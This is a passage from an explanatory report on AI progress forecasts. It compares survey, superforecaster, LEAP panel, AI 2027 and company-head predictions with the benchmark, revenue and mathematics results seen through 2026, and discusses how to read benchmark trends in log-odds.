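The wording of a question can also shift the answer by decades. The researchers' forecast was 2047 for "all tasks" and 2116, 69 years later, for "all occupations", so quoting 2116 as their forecast is as fair as quoting 2047.

Other disagreements are about AI itself. Forecasters who extend benchmark trends get dates around 2028 to 2030, and the less they trust benchmarks to reflect real work, the later their dates are. Patel treated the proofs of 2026 as a preview of what will happen in AI research. A sceptic can reply that a computer can check a proof, but good research also requires judgment that nobody can score quickly.

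Forecasters also differ over how strongly AI will speed up its own development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% when they assumed that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how soon AI will be good enough to accelerate its own development.

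In the AI Futures Project's forecast, feedback matters less for when a SAR arrives than for how quickly TED-AI follows. Extending the trend in research taste in a straight line, with no further acceleration, gives a SAR in 2027. But for TED-AI to arrive before 2028 as well, AI would have only months to go from replacing AI researchers to beating experts at virtually everything. Erdil and others who doubt the feedback could accept an early SAR and still expect a long wait for TED-AI.

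Comparing medians makes the forecasters look further apart than they are. Someone who gives AI a 55% chance of reaching a milestone by 2030 has a median before 2030, while someone who gives it 45% may have a median of 2040 if they spread the remaining probability over many decades. Kokotajlo and Lifland of AI Futures have both given ranges that extend more than a century. According to a commenter on the survey of AI safety leaders, Kokotajlo's 80% range for superintelligence in January 2026 ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165.

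## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Since 2022, AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected, especially in mathematics. *AI 2027* and the heads of AI companies are the main exceptions, as they mostly predicted faster progress than occurred. People who expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and jobs by 2026 have been right so far. But the record covers only a few years, and the people who best predicted test scores have not shared a particular view of the long run.

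### Superforecasters in 2022

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, and to try to persuade each other. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that later happened.

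| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 in 2024, but it cost $7.50. So their mistake about AI didn't come from a general habit of underestimating technology. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend.

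### Better forecasts in 2025

Around the end of 2024, 421 people, most of them early in their careers and expecting human-level AI soon, predicted where AI would be a year later. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a strong human solution scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
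| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were close on three of the five benchmarks, too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. So forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress, at least when predicting test scores a year ahead.

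Respondents did much worse on revenue. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The outdated figure explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still too low.

### Overtaken in 2026

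In October 2026, Todd published a scorecard of forecasts, including those of the LEAP panel, which Todd had joined in August 2025. Todd's own forecasts for the two benchmarks below were higher than most of the panel's.

| Measure | Forecast for end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
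| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had also forecast a score of 97% on FrontierMath for 2030, and counts the 94% reached in September 2026 as more than three years early. Part of that lead comes from Epoch AI's correction of the test in June. But the 40% score at the end of 2025 came before the correction, and was already higher than Todd's forecast for the end of 2026.

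Results on LiveCodeBench Pro surprised the panel even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that only a quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score 60% or more on the test's hard problems by 2030.

The panel underestimated how fast time horizons would grow. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best model had an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The panel's forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December implied a doubling time of about seven months. That was METR's original estimate, which METR had replaced in January with one of about four months. At the newer rate, the horizon would reach about six hours by the end of December, which was Todd's forecast. On 8 May, three days before the survey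 closed, METR measured a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early Claude Mythos.

The panel's longer-term forecast implied even slower progress. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, although even doubling every seven months would reach it in September 2027. METR's 80% horizons are too unreliable for one measurement to refute these forecasts, but the experts assumed a marked slowdown that had not begun.

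In mid-January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with a horizon of about 12 hours, and on 5 March Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. No model had yet exceeded the January forecast, but the horizon had to double only once more in the remaining ten months to reach 24 hours, compared with more than twice when Cotra made the forecast.

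Cotra also predicted a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by the end of 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, about four months ahead of the forecast at the index's usual pace.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checks ten of Cotra's less technical predictions against progress up to 13 August. AI was far ahead of the predictions in mathematics and a little ahead in games, where Claude had finished two Pokémon games. It was about on schedule in making films and organising events. Cotra found no documented case of AI organising a child's birthday party without help, and thought a wedding for 100 guests was clearly still out of reach. Overall, Cotra estimated that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted.

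### Nearly everyone missed the mathematics

In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers' combined forecast was that AI would take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals (about 2045) and 27 years to solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class (about 2050), according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In the December 2024 round, the median for a Millennium-class problem was about 2054. The forecast moved about four years later in the year reasoning models appeared, though the two rounds had different respondents.

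The LEAP panel did only slightly better in August and September 2025. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027. Todd gave 7% by December 2027. The panel disagreed widely about the chance by 2040. Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of the experts put it at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

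On 20 November 2026, thirteen months before the end of 2027, the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, "fell" to Alpöge and internal Claude models. LEAP's question counts substantial help from AI, so the result meets its condition however much of the work Alpöge did. Stricter questions remain open, including Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which requires an AI to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast from 17 forecasters on that question was December 2035.

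Few people predicted this. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did so in July 2025. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy", a dismissal that Todd counts among the worst misses. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes a similar mistake. In 2025 de Neufville doubted that language models were the right tool for forecasting world events, because they seemed poor at producing new insights. De Neufville's view changed after the models solved open mathematical problems.

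Both doubts rested on a real distinction between solving a problem with a known answer and finding something new. Todd had made the same distinction and expected a larger gap between the two, but the gap turned out to be small, at least in mathematics.

### Reading scores as if they rose in a straight line

Todd blames two mistakes for forecasts that underestimated AI progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also thought of progress in percentage points, which is probably the most common error in reading benchmarks.

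Comparing the odds of a right answer, or their logarithms (the *log-odds*), avoids this error.

| Rise in score | Odds multiply by | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2.04 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| 10% to 12% | 1.23 | 0.20 |

Measured this way, a rise from 2% to 4% is almost as large as one from 10% to 20%, and three and a half times as large as one from 10% to 12%. A forecaster who looks only at percentage points would see the rises from 2% to 4% and from 10% to 12% as equally small, and the rise from 10% to 20% as much larger.

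The difference grows quickly. If the best score on a new test rises from 2% to 10% in its first year, someone who expects another 8 points each year predicts 18% and then 26%. If the odds of a correct answer instead keep growing by the same factor, 5.4 a year, the score rises to 38% and then 77%.

Above 50%, the same mistake of extending scores in a straight line makes forecasts too high. If a score rises from 55% to 75% in a year, a straight line gives 95% for the next year, while steady growth in the odds of a correct answer gives 88%. This may be why some people expect the last few points on a test to come as easily as the earlier ones.

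Steady growth in the odds is only a rule of thumb, and it would not have corrected every forecast. When the 421 forecasters predicted SWE-bench scores, the best model was already at about 72%. They expected 88%, but the actual result was 80.9%, about half the expected gain in log-odds. Epoch AI found no convincing explanation for the shortfall and suggested that it might be chance.

### *AI 2027*, graded by its authors

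Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario by comparing how fast each measurable quantity had moved with its pace in the scenario. A grade of 100% means the quantity moved as fast as in the scenario, and 50% means it moved half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%, and a preliminary update in July put it at about 75%.

The predictions behind those averages varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. By September 2026, Anthropic's was around $65 billion, compared with $38 billion for the leading company in the scenario. The scenario had a company reaching a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, two months after publication, but OpenAI took until October, about three times as long. The scenario also had the SWE-bench score rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025,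 while the best real model scored 74.5%.

The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first average within categories, which gives 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they think this is a worse guide. Their published time-horizon graph contained an error, so the grade for time horizons is 66% against the published curve and 104% against the curve their model should have produced.

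A pace of 65% to 75% is a good result for a scenario that many critics dismissed as science fiction. Todd calls it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. The grade for 2025 is much weaker evidence about the scenario's most dramatic claim, that AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence within a year, because that part doesn't start until 2027.

Many people in the AI industry had hoped that training models on mathematics and code would also make them better at work that is hard to check. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, that hope faded during 2025 because the new reasoning models improved far more at work that is easy to check than at anything else.

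### Small effects on the economy

Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026, and there hasn't been one. LEAP panellists mostly expected people to use AI for about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%, which is still small.

These successes were easier to achieve than a correct forecast of a test score, because GDP and employment normally change slowly and predicting little change from last year is usually accurate. This is partly why a rule that predicted no change beat most individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament.

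Forecasters got the economy right and AI revenue badly wrong. Both were possible because annualised revenue of $100 billion is only about 0.3% of American GDP, so revenue can double several times, faster than anyone expects, before it shows up in national statistics. Forecasters who predict small economic effects because past effects were small will be right until the effects become large.

### What a track record can show

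The people who best predicted 2025 disagree about when AI will match human cognition. Among the 421 forecasters, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk.

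Two people can predict the same benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose predicted dates for human-level AI differ largely because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to progress towards it. Correct benchmark forecasts therefore can't show which of them is right. Forecasts about real work could, but hardly anyone has made any that are precise enough to score.

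The choice of questions also makes AI look more capable than it is, because forecasting contests need questions with clear answers and models are best at tasks with clear answers. Cotra makes this point about the ten predictions for 2026, chosen partly because they were easy to specify. The two predictions about organising parties and weddings were the closest to ordinary office work, and AI progress was not ahead of either prediction.

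Many scorers are also grading their own forecasts or their allies'. Lifland and Kokotajlo scored their own scenario. Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and so has a reason to find that AI was underestimated. Cotra delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable was more generous than Sol on the party question and, at first, on the film question. Cotra sided with Sol on the party question. But all of these scorers published their misses, and anyone can check most of the outcomes against public numbers.

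Judgments of a forecast's accuracy can depend on who makes them, as a dispute over AI's own forecasting ability shows. In early 2026, superforecasters on the LEAP panel predicted that AI would beat top human forecasters on a test called ForecastBench by 2028, while experts said 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, so AI had matched a two-year-old result.

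The objection is sound, but Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and would lose business if AI systems matched them. De Neufville, who thinks AI systems are close to doing so, works with a company that builds them. The fairest evidence comes from live contests in which people and AI systems forecast the same questions. In August 2026, AI systems held first place and four others in the top ten of one such contest, the Metaculus Cup. This suggests that they forecast nearly as well as strong human forecasters, though the contest is open to anyone and may not have included the best superforecasters.

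The most serious limit of this evidence is that many of the misses may share a cause. The four AI results in the 2022 tournament were not independent, because larger models and better training raised all the scores together. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. The surprises of 2026 probably also share a cause. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks improved mathematics scores, programming scores and time horizons at once, so anyone who underestimated it predicted progress that was too slow on all three.

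Eighteen months of forecasts that were too slow are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to a dozen. They are a good reason to give the recent, faster trend more weight than the old one, but not to move every date earlier automatically, since a single slowdown could make all of the next forecasts too fast.

### Discounting what company heads say

The heads of AI companies have made bolder predictions than almost anyone, and they have an obvious reason to. A reader's comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that they are under pressure from investors and competitors to give the shortest dates they can, and asks why anyone should trust them more than the head of a tobacco or cryptocurrency company. Three of their dated predictions have passed their deadlines:

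- In March 2024 Elon Musk of xAI wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". It wasn't. In February 2026 the best agents still failed all three of the tasks from Anson Ho's job at Epoch AI.
- In January 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that in that year "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and change what companies produce. Personal-assistant agents struggled to find users in 2025, but coding agents spread fast. By September, Claude Code was earning Anthropic more than $500 million a year.
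- In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. That did not happen across the software industry by September 2025, and Amodei did not specify whose code.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks all three as misses. By September 2026 it had settled five well-known predictions and found only one correct, the prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The fourth miss was Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The verdict on Altman seems harsh, given his use of "may" and the success of coding agents.

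One correct prediction in five is weak evidence that forecasts are poor, because the sample is tiny and far from random. The ledger covers the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be the most extreme. Predictions with short deadlines also settle first, and they are the most likely to be too bold. Six more predictions were still open, and the ledger listed three of them as on track.

Todd is much less critical, arguing that company heads were only a little too optimistic and that it would have been a good rule to expect what they promised in six months to take six to 18 months. The two assessments are compatible, because a prediction that comes true three months late is recorded as a miss in the ledger but is nearly right by Todd's standard.

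Todd's rule multiplies the promised wait by up to three, which seems about right for short-range claims about model capabilities. Few forecasters without a commercial interest did better on mathematics in 2026 than those with one, and most did worse. Commercial interest is therefore a reason to expect a predicted capability to arrive late, but only a weak reason to expect that it will never arrive.

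The rule is much less useful for distant or vague claims. Tripling the wait in Musk's prediction moves the deadline to the middle of 2029, so the adjusted prediction cannot be proved wrong until then. In January 2025, Amodei gave 2027 as the date when AI would surpass human intelligence. The rule turns that date into a range from 2027 to about 2031, which is wide enough to include many independent forecasts. Nobody has shown that a factor based on promises about the next six months also applies to promises about the next five years.

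Company heads have the best record when forecasting a few months ahead, where their knowledge of unreleased models is most valuable. They have little more evidence than anyone else about when AI will reach human level, and they have the strongest interest in an early answer to that question, so their forecasts of that date deserve no extra weight beyond the evidence they publish.
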